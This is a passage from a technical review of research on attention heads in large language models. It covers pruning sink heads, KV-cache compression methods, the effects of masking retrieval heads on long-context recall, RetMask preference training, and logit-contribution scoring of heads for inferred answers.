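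The code chose a new set of heads for every prompt, so the 12 per cent also can't be permanently deleted from the model. A head that is off for one text can be needed for another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which zeroing a head made no difference on Wikipedia articles but did on code from GitHub. The method also saves no computation as it stands, because the program has to compute a head's output before checking whether it is short.

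### Removing sink heads one at a time

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) disabled heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024) and Qwen3-4B (1,152) and measured accuracy on MMLU. Disabling a head with a high sink score (its average attention weight on the first token) left accuracy close to the original in all three models, as expected if sink heads contribute little. Disabling heads with low sink scores had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most visibly in Gemma-3-4B. Sok and colleagues suggest that Gemma has less duplication because it has fewer heads.

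The high-sink heads were concentrated in the later layers, which fits earlier reports that later layers are easier to prune. Llama-3.1-8B was a partial exception, because some of its early layers also had high sink scores, and removing heads there occasionally lowered accuracy. The sweep is fairly weak evidence on its own, since removing a single head of any kind usually does little harm, as the 2019 results suggested. The heads that did cause harm when removed, though, mostly had low sink scores.

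A study of a model that also processes audio and video found no such pattern. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, whose residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token. They used AVHBench, which tests whether the model reports sounds or sights that are not in a video. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised the result by 1.36 points, and removing another with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91. The head with the highest score of the six they list, 0.88, lowered it by 2.68. (Each figure is the sum of the changes on the benchmark's two parts.)

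Yoo and colleagues picked these six heads to illustrate opposite effects, and a sweep over hundreds of heads will always produce some gains and losses by chance. The small gains could easily be noise. The larger losses are less likely to be noise, and they show that a head with a high sink score can still be useful.

Their explanation is that the sink's value vector is short but not zero. Since most positions attend strongly to the sink, the term $a_0 v_0$ is nearly the same at all of them and acts as a shared bias, which later layers may have learned to rely on. If that is right, repeating the sweep with mean ablation should do less damage, because it would keep most of the shared term.

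A model can depend on the sink token even if it can spare many of the heads that attend to it. Yoo and colleagues zeroed the largest number in the sink token's key vectors, which removed most of the attention to the sink throughout the model. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos with sound, fell from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent. Attention moved from the near-empty sink to tokens with content, so heads that had been nearly off were presumably adding unwanted information.

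### Letting a head see only the beginning and the end

Instead of removing a head, one can limit which tokens it attends to in order to save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and can become larger than the model. A "streaming head" uses only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it doesn't need the rest of its cache.

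Xiao and colleagues introduced a method for finding such heads, DuoAttention, in 2024. Liu, Zhang and Song (2025), in *ZIGZAGATTENTION*, describe how it works. Each head gets a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of its output:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

The $\alpha$ values start at 1, so every head initially sees the whole text. In training, the model has to reproduce passkeys hidden at various depths in long synthetic texts. The loss is the squared difference between the final hidden states of the mixed and original models during the answer, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the $\alpha$ values. The penalty pushes each $\alpha$ towards 0, and an $\alpha$ stays high only if restricting that head would change the hidden states too much. After training, the user chooses what proportion of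 heads to restrict, and those with the lowest $\alpha$ values become streaming heads. The others still see the full text, and many of them should be retrieval heads, since the training task is to copy a string from a long text.

Liu and colleagues ran DuoAttention on a version of Llama-3-8B adapted to long texts, restricting half the heads to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. The average score on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, fell from 39.78 to 39.45, while the MMLU score rose from 62.31 to 62.56. The largest change on the three short-text tests was on DROP, where the score fell from 44.18 to 42.07. DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage. The loss is small, but DROP depends more than the other two tests on working with a given text.

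MMLU is a weak test of restricting heads to a 256-token window, because that window often covers the whole question and its four options. The restricted heads can then still attend to nearly everything the answer depends on. The LongBench result is more informative because the documents are far longer than 384 tokens.

The choice of which half of the heads to restrict also matters. Liu and colleagues' method, ZigZagAttention, starts from the same $\alpha$ values as DuoAttention but makes all heads in a layer the same kind, which is faster to compute but means restricting some heads that DuoAttention would have left alone. With half the heads restricted, the LongBench average fell to 38.44, only about one point lower than with DuoAttention, but scores on some tasks changed more. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the original model scored 29.3, DuoAttention 28.4 and ZigZagAttention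 23.7. On 2WikiMQA, where an answer combines facts from several documents, the scores were 28.9, 29.9 and 23.6, in the same order. ZigZagAttention gained seven points on one of the code completion tasks, which offset much of these losses in the average. Neither method was compared with restricting a random half of the heads, so the results don't show how much better it is to choose heads by $\alpha$ than at random.

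### Giving heads unequal memory

DuoAttention sorts heads into two kinds once and for all. Newer methods give each head its own amount of memory and decide anew for each prompt. In PeekKV, which Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, tested on two models, the model first reads the whole prompt and begins to answer. At the first meaningful token of the answer, the program records the largest weight each head puts on any single token of the prompt, leaving out the sink and the most recent tokens. Heads that share keys and values also share a cache, so the program adds up their scores. If $\hat{S}_g$ is group $g$'s share of the total score, the group may keep

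$$c_g = \min(r + \hat{S}_g P,\; c)$$

tokens, where $r$ is a minimum for every group, $c$ is a maximum, and $P$ sets the overall budget. Each group keeps the tokens whose removal would change its output most.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 89.9 on RULER with a tenth of its usual cache, compared with 93.9 with the full cache. RULER is a set of synthetic tests that includes finding facts in texts of 16,000 tokens. On LongBench, the model scored 48.7 with 1.5 per cent of the cache, about 139 tokens per group, compared with 50.8 with the full cache. Mistral-7B-Instruct lost more with the same cache reductions, falling from 85.8 to 75.9 on RULER and from 43.0 to 39.2 on LongBench.

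Go and Park also tested StreamingLLM, which restricts every head to the first and most recent tokens. At the same budget, it scored just 19.0 on RULER with the Llama model, so at least some heads need access to the middle of the text. On LongBench, however, it scored 39.7 out of a possible 50.8 with only 139 tokens. Many LongBench questions must therefore be answerable from the end of the prompt or from stored knowledge, so a good LongBench score is weaker evidence of intact context use than a good RULER score.

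Most of the gap between StreamingLLM and PeekKV on RULER comes from keeping better tokens, not from dividing memory unequally among heads. SnapKV, an older method that gives all heads equal memory but keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, already scored 70.4. Choosing the right heads accounts for a good part of the rest. PeekKV lost only 0.6 points when Go and Park took the token scores from the reading stage instead of the start of the answer, but its score fell to 78.7 when they took the head scores from the reading stage too.

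Different heads are active while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the answer. Go and Park ranked heads by how strongly they focused on single prompt tokens while the model wrote the whole answer. The ranking at the last prompt token had a correlation of only 0.58 with this overall ranking, compared with 0.77 for the ranking at the first answer token. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems, answers usually start with formatting or keywords such as "def", and the correlation at the first answer token was only 0.41. It rose to 0.77 at the first token with real content. A head that looks idle while the model reads the prompt may therefore be needed to write the answer.

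The effect of the restriction varied by task. With 20 per cent of the cache, the Llama model's score on the simplest tool-calling requests barely changed (94 to 92), but its score on the set that was hardest for it fell from 67 to 40. With 40 per cent of the cache, Llama's HumanEval score rose slightly from 69.5 to 72.0, a difference of about four of the 164 problems, while Mistral's fell from 42.1 to 31.1.

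*ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives more memory to heads that spread their attention over many tokens and less to heads that concentrate on a few, whereas PeekKV gives more to heads that focus on one token in the prompt. ChampionKV can save memory on a concentrated head because a few tokens are enough to keep most of its attention, whether the head attends to a sink or to the crucial fact. PeekKV ignores the sink, so a high score marks a head that attends to something specific. PeekKV gives that head more memory in case it needs other tokens later in the answer.

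ChampionKV provides some evidence from a much larger model than other studies in this area used. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it raised SnapKV's RULER score by 1.3 points to 96.0 with a fifth of the cache, and by 2.6 points to 99.5 with two fifths. Results were mixed on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, where Ada-KV, an older method that also divides memory unequally, had the better LongBench average in most cases. These results don't settle which rule for dividing memory is better, and the answer may depend on the model.

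These cache results don't show that the restricted heads are unimportant. SnapKV, PeekKV and ChampionKV choose which tokens to keep after the model has seen the question, so the heads still receive the few tokens that matter most for that question. A second question about the same document might depend on tokens the method has already deleted. Go and Park name multi-turn conversations as a known weakness of methods that delete parts of the cache.

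### Little loss on which test?

The studies that removed heads outright mainly used multiple-choice questions. The answer is a single choice, though the prompts can be long (an MMLU prompt with five solved examples runs to about 3,000 tokens). Sok and colleagues show how much the answer format matters. They removed the heads with the highest sink scores, at a pruning ratio of one eighth, and tested the same pruned models on both multiple-choice and written answers. The table gives scores in per cent, before and after pruning.

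| Test | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, average | 64.8 → 64.1 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| GSM8K (worked solutions to school maths problems) | 39.2 → 26.3 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 86.1 → 31.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 75.0 → 54.3 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 60.5 → 58.8 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 44.2 → 37.6 |
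| GovReport (summaries of long reports) | 27.0 → 14.0 | 30.2 → 23.7 | 30.0 → 23.5 |

Qwen3-4B lost 0.6 points on the multiple-choice average and 54.4 points on GSM8K. Errors that accumulate over a long answer could explain much of the difference. If disabling heads added a 1 per cent risk of an unrecoverable error at each of 100 tokens, only 37 per cent of the otherwise correct solutions would remain correct, which happens to be the share that Qwen3-4B kept. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite the risk of accumulating errors as their reason for not testing generated text. But accumulation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B still lost seven points on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few words long.

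Multiple-choice scores also don't reflect damage to the model's ordinary predictions. On Wikipedia text, Sok and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 7.7 to 11.2. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token therefore fell by about 31 per cent, while the multiple-choice average fell by less than half a point.

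Sok and colleagues' method of choosing heads probably made the contrast larger. They calculated the sink scores on MMLU questions, at the first step of the answer. A head that is idle then may become active 50 tokens into a maths solution, which would fit Go and Park's finding that the active heads change between reading and writing. Scores calculated while the model writes solutions might identify a different set of heads that can be removed with less harm, but none of these studies tried this.

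The long-text results are harder to interpret. On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several documents, pruning lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 12.8 to 8.4 and Gemma-3-4B's from 7.1 to 4.8, about a third in both cases. But Sok and colleagues limited all texts to 4,096 tokens, and even the intact models did very poorly compared with the long-context Llama-3-8B that Liu and colleagues used, which scored 40.9 on the same task. Because the intact models scored so low, it is hard to judge from a drop of a few points how well the pruned models can still find and combine facts.

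There is also a limit to how much attention can be removed, even when sink scores are used to select it. Sok and colleagues removed the 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 attention layers with the highest average sink scores, which held an eighth of the model's parameters. Perplexity rose from 10 to over two million, and the average multiple-choice score fell to 33.1 per cent, about what guessing would give.

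For the smaller cuts, the drop in the multiple-choice average barely predicted which model would lose more on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B lost nearly the same amount on the multiple-choice average, but Llama kept nine tenths of its original GSM8K score, while Qwen kept little more than a third.

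## What happens to copying from a long text when copying heads are removed?

StreamingLLM's low RULER score suggests that some heads must read the middle of a long text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads by searching for ones that copy tokens from the prompt into the answer, which they called retrieval heads. They studied models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, all with 6 to 34 billion parameters except the larger Mixtral 8×7B.

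### The retrieval score

The score comes from needle tests. At each step of the answer, the program finds the token that each head attends to most. The head gets credit if that token lies inside the needle and is also the token the model is about to write. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied in this way, then

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

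Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word, and the model reproduces it correctly. When the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", the head attends most to the same word in the needle. When the model writes "eat", the head attends most to the first token of the prompt; for "a", to a different "a" elsewhere in the text; and for "in", to "sandwich" in the needle. Three of the six steps count, so the head's score is 0.5.

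Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model. The tests used three needles, each with its own question and surrounding text, and placed each needle at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They checked that the models could not answer the questions from stored knowledge. A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1, meaning it copied more than a tenth of the needle's tokens on average. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73 per cent never copied anything. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated at more than 0.8, so the fine-tuned models mostly use the same retrieval heads as the base model. The correlation between model families was below 0.1.

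The score can miss useful heads because it only considers the most-attended token. A head that puts half its attention on an attention sink and 40 per cent on the right word gets no credit, even though the word supplies most of the head's output because the sink's value vector is short. The score can also count induction heads. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head attends to "sandwich" in the needle, which raises the head's score. Because the score requires literal copying, it is a poor measure of how much heads help with inferred answers. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead scores heads by how much they attend from a question to the relevant document, using realistic tasks.

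### How much copying the model loses

Wu and colleagues ran a new set of needle tests, masking either the heads with the highest scores or the same number of random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered it much less.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found a similar contrast in two newer models. The needle was a random five-character code in a text of up to 4,096 tokens, and an answer counted only if it contained the exact code. OLMo-2-7B went from finding every code to finding none when Bayram zeroed 87 retrieval heads. Qwen2.5-7B still found 58 per cent of the codes without its 58 retrieval heads. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did not change how many codes either model found.

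Qwen's remaining 58 per cent suggests that the list of heads was incomplete. Bayram chose heads that attended most to the needle at the position where the answer begins. A stricter score, which tracks attention as the model writes each token of the code, gave a rather different list. Only 22 per cent of the heads on either list were on both in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 47 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. Which heads count as retrieval heads therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

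A narrower intervention by Bayram shows that the damage comes at least partly from losing the selection of tokens. The models in these tests use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Fast-rotating pairs help to distinguish nearby positions, while slow-rotating pairs stay informative over long distances. Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 numbers in each of OLMo-2-7B's top 30 retrieval heads. The model then found only 17.5 per cent of the codes, compared with 98 per cent when 32 random numbers were zeroed instead. Because RoPE rotates only queries and keys, this edit disrupts which tokens the heads attend to without changing their OV circuits.

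A milder version, which zeroed 16 numbers, lowered recall to 88.5 per cent and raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9 per cent. The same edit to an equal number of other heads in the same layers did not affect recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 16-number edit lowered recall to 31 per cent and raised perplexity by 10 per cent, so its retrieval heads seem to have other functions too.

Comparing retrieval heads with random heads from anywhere in the model can exaggerate how special retrieval heads are. Li, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. They ranked heads by attention from the question to the evidence and masked the top 5 per cent (58 heads). The table shows accuracy when the needle was an image.

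| Heads masked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0 |
| 58 random heads | 35.7 |
| 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads | 22.8 |
| 58 retrieval heads | 0.0 |

Masking other heads from the same layers caused nearly three fifths as much loss as masking the retrieval heads. The retrieval heads mattered more, but a control that ignored which layers the heads came from would have made the difference look much larger. The intact model found only 55 per cent of the image needles, so it may have been easier to disrupt than models that find every text needle.

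Li and colleagues also tested whether masking harms the model by removing something other than retrieval. They left the 58 heads running and blocked only their attention from the question and answer to the needle. Accuracy fell from 100 to 20.6 per cent on text needles and from 55 to 0 per cent on image needles. This is stronger evidence that the heads perform retrieval than ordinary masking provides, because the heads could still attend to everything else. The method works only when the experimenter knows where the needle is.

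Masking the heads only while Qwen3-VL-8B wrote its answer did much less damage than also masking them while it read the prompt. Some of the retrieval must therefore happen before the first word of the answer, as heads move information from the text to the question's tokens. Wu and colleagues' score can miss heads that do this, because it measures attention only during the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested more realistic questions, which GPT-4 wrote about single paragraphs of recent news articles that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 could not have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered the model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2 per cent in one comparison and 23.1 per cent in another. Masking random heads made no significant difference. The drop may have been smaller than on the needle test partly because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

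Li and colleagues found much larger losses on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Masking the retrieval heads for four kinds of needle together lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long illustrated documents, from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent. On SlideVQA, a set of questions about slide decks, the score fell from 71.2 to 8.9 per cent. Masking the same number of random heads lowered the two scores to 32.2 and 52.6 per cent, so removing that many heads of any kind reduced performance considerably.

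### Partial answers first, then invention

One needle in Wu and colleagues' tests was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. When they masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the model gave incomplete answers, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not the park. This typically started once they had masked the heads with scores above 0.4.

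This is probably because different heads copy different parts of the needle. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 heads did. Weaker heads copied only certain words or phrases, so once the strong heads were removed, the rest could copy only fragments.

Invented answers became more common as more heads were masked. With its top retrieval heads masked, the long-text Llama-2-7B recommended going to the beach. The answer is fluent and plausible, so a reader who had not seen the needle would have no reason to doubt it. The model presumably drew on what people usually say about San Francisco. Bayram's results can't show this shift from partial copying to invention, because a random code gives the model no common answer to draw on, and an exact-match test scores both a half-copied code and an invented one as zero.

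A third error, wrong extraction, occurs when the model copies something irrelevant from elsewhere in the text. Wu and colleagues saw it even without masking, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. When the model invented an answer, the same heads attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink. When the answer was incomplete, they did not attend to the words the model left out.

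Attention patterns in failed answers can't by themselves show what caused the failures, and Wu and colleagues describe typical cases instead of counting them. But the pattern for invented answers fits the masking results. When the intact model's retrieval heads attend to the attention sink, they are nearly off, so the model is in almost the same state as one with disabled retrieval heads.

Masking enough heads can disrupt a model's writing, although Wu and colleagues concluded that masking affects factual accuracy but not fluency. When Li and colleagues masked the top 1 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's heads for image retrieval, 1 per cent of its answers on MMLongBench-Doc got stuck repeating a phrase. This rose to 6.4 per cent of answers with 5 per cent of heads masked, and to 28.4 per cent with 10 per cent masked. Accuracy at the three levels was 23.3, 10.0 and 3.3 per cent. Near-zero scores after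 heavy masking may therefore be partly due to the model losing the ability to finish a sentence.

### Why step-by-step answers suffer more

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Masking retrieval heads hardly changed the model's scores when it had to answer immediately, but lowered them markedly when it reasoned step by step. In typical errors, the model failed to use information in the question and generated invented details instead.

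Their explanation is that immediate answers come from stored knowledge, which they locate mainly in the MLPs, while each step of written reasoning has to refer back to the question or to earlier steps. This makes sense for MMLU but not for GSM8K, because the numbers in each GSM8K problem appear only in the prompt. A model of this size probably solves few such problems without writing out the steps, so its score for immediate answers may already have been too low to fall much.

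Masking retrieval heads can also harm immediate answers. On four tests of reasoning about images, Li and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by an average of 24.3 points when the model answered immediately and 38.8 when it reasoned first. On these tests, even an immediate answer often depends on a picture in the prompt. In one case, the masked model replied that it did not have enough information, although the prompt included the diagram it needed. Li and colleagues point out that the damage can also accumulate over more steps in longer answers, which could explain some of the difference between the two formats.

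*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) gives more direct evidence that written reasoning involves repeated retrieval. It studies how a Qwen and a Gemma model count items in a long text by first listing them. For each task, it used one set of examples to select the heads that scored highest when the model was finding the next item. On another set, it zeroed those heads from that point onwards. This made the models worse at producing the next item. The heads are therefore needed for an individual step of the reasoning, which a lower final score alone would not show.

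### Different heads for different tokens

Wu and colleagues had noticed that most retrieval heads copy only some of the time. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked this token by token in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*. They counted a head as active at a step if the token it attended to most was in the needle and was the token the model was about to write. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of 1,024 heads were active at some step, but only about 13 at a time. On average, only 28 per cent of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both. In Qwen3-8B, 415 of 1,152 heads were active at some step, with about 20 at a time.

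To test whether these momentary heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for each token. The first run identified the active heads, and the second masked them while the model chose its token again. On Llama-3.1-8B, this did far more damage than masking the same average number of heads from the top of a fixed list or at random. In a separate test with 5,000-token texts, accuracy had fallen from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time they were masking up to 20 active heads at each step. About 13 heads are active at an average step, so masking up to 20 removes all of them at most steps.

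Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of heads can't replace the active heads. But the comparison is uneven, because the first run identifies exactly those heads that attend to the token about to be written, and the second run removes them. A fixed list is chosen without that information. Some of its heads have nothing to copy at a given step, so masking them has little effect, and some of the heads that are copying at that step remain in place.

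The controls also match the number of masked heads only on average. If 25 heads are active at one step, the first method masks all 25, while the fixed list still masks about 13. The scoring then magnifies any difference. The needle was a UUID, a random 36-character identifier, and a single wrong character made the whole answer a failure. If such a string took 20 tokens and the masked model got each one right 90 per cent of the time, it would reproduce the whole string only 12 per cent of the time.

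The study's figures suggest that the active heads mostly come from a fixed pool after all. Lin and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the active heads and the fixed list fell from 0.35 for the list's top 20 heads to 0.12 for its top 100. They conclude from this that even a longer list leaves out most active heads.

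But the overlap between 13 heads and a list of 100 can't exceed about 0.13, even if all 13 are on the list. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so an average overlap of 0.1236 means that, on average, at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads were in the top 100. By the same reasoning, at least 10.5 were in the top 50 and at least 7 in the top 20.

A fairer test would compare active heads with other active heads, for example by masking five from the top of the fixed list in one condition and five that are rarely active in another. If the rare heads were irreplaceable, masking them should do as much harm as masking the top ones. Lin and colleagues observed that masking some active heads made others, often from the top 20, start to copy, but not enough to keep accuracy from falling.

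Another experiment compared heads chosen anew at each step with the same number of fixed heads. A small network was trained to predict the active heads from the model's internal state, and its top five predictions determined which passages the model could see while answering HotpotQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6 per cent of the questions exactly right with the predicted heads and 39.8 per cent with five fixed heads. With ten heads, the scores were nearly equal (28.6 and 28.0), and in Llama-3.2-3B the five fixed heads did better (42.8 against 38.4). Choosing heads anew at each step may help, but the benefit is much smaller and less consistent than the masking experiment suggests.

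### Using the damaged model for training

If disabling retrieval heads causes a particular kind of error, the damaged model can provide examples of what to avoid. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, built a training method called RetMask on this idea. For each of about 294,000 chat prompts, they generated one response from the intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one from a copy with its 40 strongest retrieval heads zeroed. They then trained the model to prefer the intact response $y_w$ to the damaged one $y_l$ by minimising

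$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over the prompts $x$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the two must differ. The loss falls as the intact response becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the damaged one. This method is known as direct preference optimisation.

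The number of heads to mask had to be chosen carefully, because masking too many produces responses so bad that they would mostly teach the model to avoid gibberish. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, masking 30 to 50 retrieval heads lowered Llama's score without ruining it, but masking more than 60 pushed it below 10 per cent.

Zeroing retrieval heads also damaged responses to short prompts, which averaged 64 tokens. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, the model shortened the name to "Chengdu" and dropped part of the street address. It got both right when the same number of other heads were zeroed instead. In other examples, the model without retrieval heads ignored a required output format or contradicted its own reasoning.

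Training on these short chats raised Llama's average on HELMET, a collection of seven kinds of long-text task, from 46.40 to 48.68 with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Training against a copy with other heads zeroed raised it to 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not depend on retrieval heads. On ranking passages by relevance, Ma and Okazaki's method raised the score from 13.7 to 18.2, while the version with other heads lowered it to 11.4. On writing answers with citations, their method raised the score from 3.1 to 5.3, and the version with other heads raised it to 3.5.

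The evidence from Qwen3-8B is much weaker. RetMask raised its HELMET average from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length. Training against a copy with random heads zeroed gave 45.86 in one of the study's tables and 45.37 in another, so it is unclear which version did better. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small can't be told from chance.

Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen gains less because its copying is spread over more heads, so the remaining heads partly make up for the masked ones and the damaged responses are less distinctive. They also found gains in two 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 models, and gains were generally larger in models whose copying was concentrated in fewer heads. But that pattern is based on four models, and the Olmo results changed after they corrected an error in their code.

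These gains support a causal role for retrieval heads only indirectly. The training compares whole responses and doesn't target the heads, so it shows that masking them produces errors that are useful to train against. As expected, training raised the average retrieval score of Llama's 40 masked heads by 0.051, compared with only 0.001 for the other heads. Masking the same 40 heads in the trained model would be a more direct test, because the gain on long texts should disappear if it depends on them.

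## What happens when the answer must be inferred from the text?

Copying heads are easy to recognise because the token they attend to is the token the model writes next. But many questions require the model to infer the answer from other tokens. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character has been to Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and raise the logit of "Yuki". Wu and colleagues' retrieval score does not count this contribution, because the head attends to a different token from the one the model writes.

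Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use this case to argue for scoring heads by their contribution to the logits. In their illustration, one head puts 30 per cent of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but has almost no effect on the logit of the answer, "Yuki". Another puts only 8 per cent there but raises that logit by 1.3. Ranking by attention would favour the first head, even though the second contributes more to the answer.

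Gema and colleagues say that a head's OV circuit transforms what the head reads. That could be enough to turn "Paris" into "France", since that link holds in every text. But it can't alone explain how a head reads a landmark and writes Yuki's name, because the OV circuit's weights are fixed and can't contain a fact that is true only in this text. The name must already be in the vector at "Tower", presumably because an earlier head put it there. This works only if the name comes before the landmark, since a token's vector can't contain anything from later tokens.

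### Questions that share no words with the passage

To find such heads, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa (short for "no literal matching"), a needle test that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, so it needs stored knowledge as well as the text. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), each needle has a character's name and one attribute, and supports both one-hop and two-hop questions. A two-hop question might ask who has been to Saxony, the German state that Dresden is in.

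NoLiMa removes the overlap between the question and the needle, but the answer, "Yuki", still appears in the needle, so an ordinary copying head could supply the name once the model has found the right sentence. Yet the best head's average copying score was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests and only 0.03 on NoLiMa. This fits the idea that heads pick up the name from other words in the sentence. Tokenization could also explain part of the drop, because the score requires identical tokens and many tokenizers encode a name differently at the start of an answer than in the middle of a sentence.

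NoLiMa is hard even for intact models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent with 4,000 tokens of text to 17.2 per cent with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent. Gema and colleagues used texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so disabling heads could lower accuracy by more than it could with longer texts.

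### Scoring a head by what it writes

Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), starts with trials that the model answers correctly. At each step where the model writes a token $y$ of the right answer, the program calculates how much the head raises the logit of $y$ through each earlier token $j$:

$$\phi_j = a_j \; u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

As before, $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value vector and $W_O$ is the output projection. $u_y$ is the row of the model's final matrix that produces the logit of $y$. If the head attends strongly to a token but writes nothing in the direction of $u_y$, $\phi_j$ is close to zero.

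The program then compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $m$ tokens and the whole context has $N$, the two sums are

$$\Phi^+ = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j, \qquad \Phi^- = \frac{m}{N-m} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to the length of the needle. The head's score is the average of $\Phi^+ - \Phi^-$ over all answer steps in all trials. Subtracting $\Phi^-$ cancels the contribution of heads that promote the name equally from everywhere in the text.

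Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but typical numbers for one head in Qwen3-8B. The needle takes up 12 tokens of a 3,000-token context and mentions Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki. The needle tokens add a total of 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the difference is about 4.5. More than nine tenths of the head's total contribution to the logit comes from outside the needle, but the head still gets a high score because an average needle token contributes about 20 times as much as an average token elsewhere.

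### Disabling the heads in Qwen3-8B

Gema and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their queries with a fixed average query calculated from 50 trials. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform, although a fixed query can still give some tokens more weight than others.

The effect of disabling attention heads was measured on 800 new NoLiMa trials with ROUGE-L, which here is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produces in the right order. With no heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

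| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score, from ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score, from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Fifty heads are about 4 per cent of the model's 1,152. The results were similar in most of the other models. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

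Disabling the same heads also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests, which rely on literal copying, in five of the six models, though by less than on NoLiMa. LOCOS therefore finds a mixture of heads, some of which help with both kinds of question.

### Stored facts and the dissociation score

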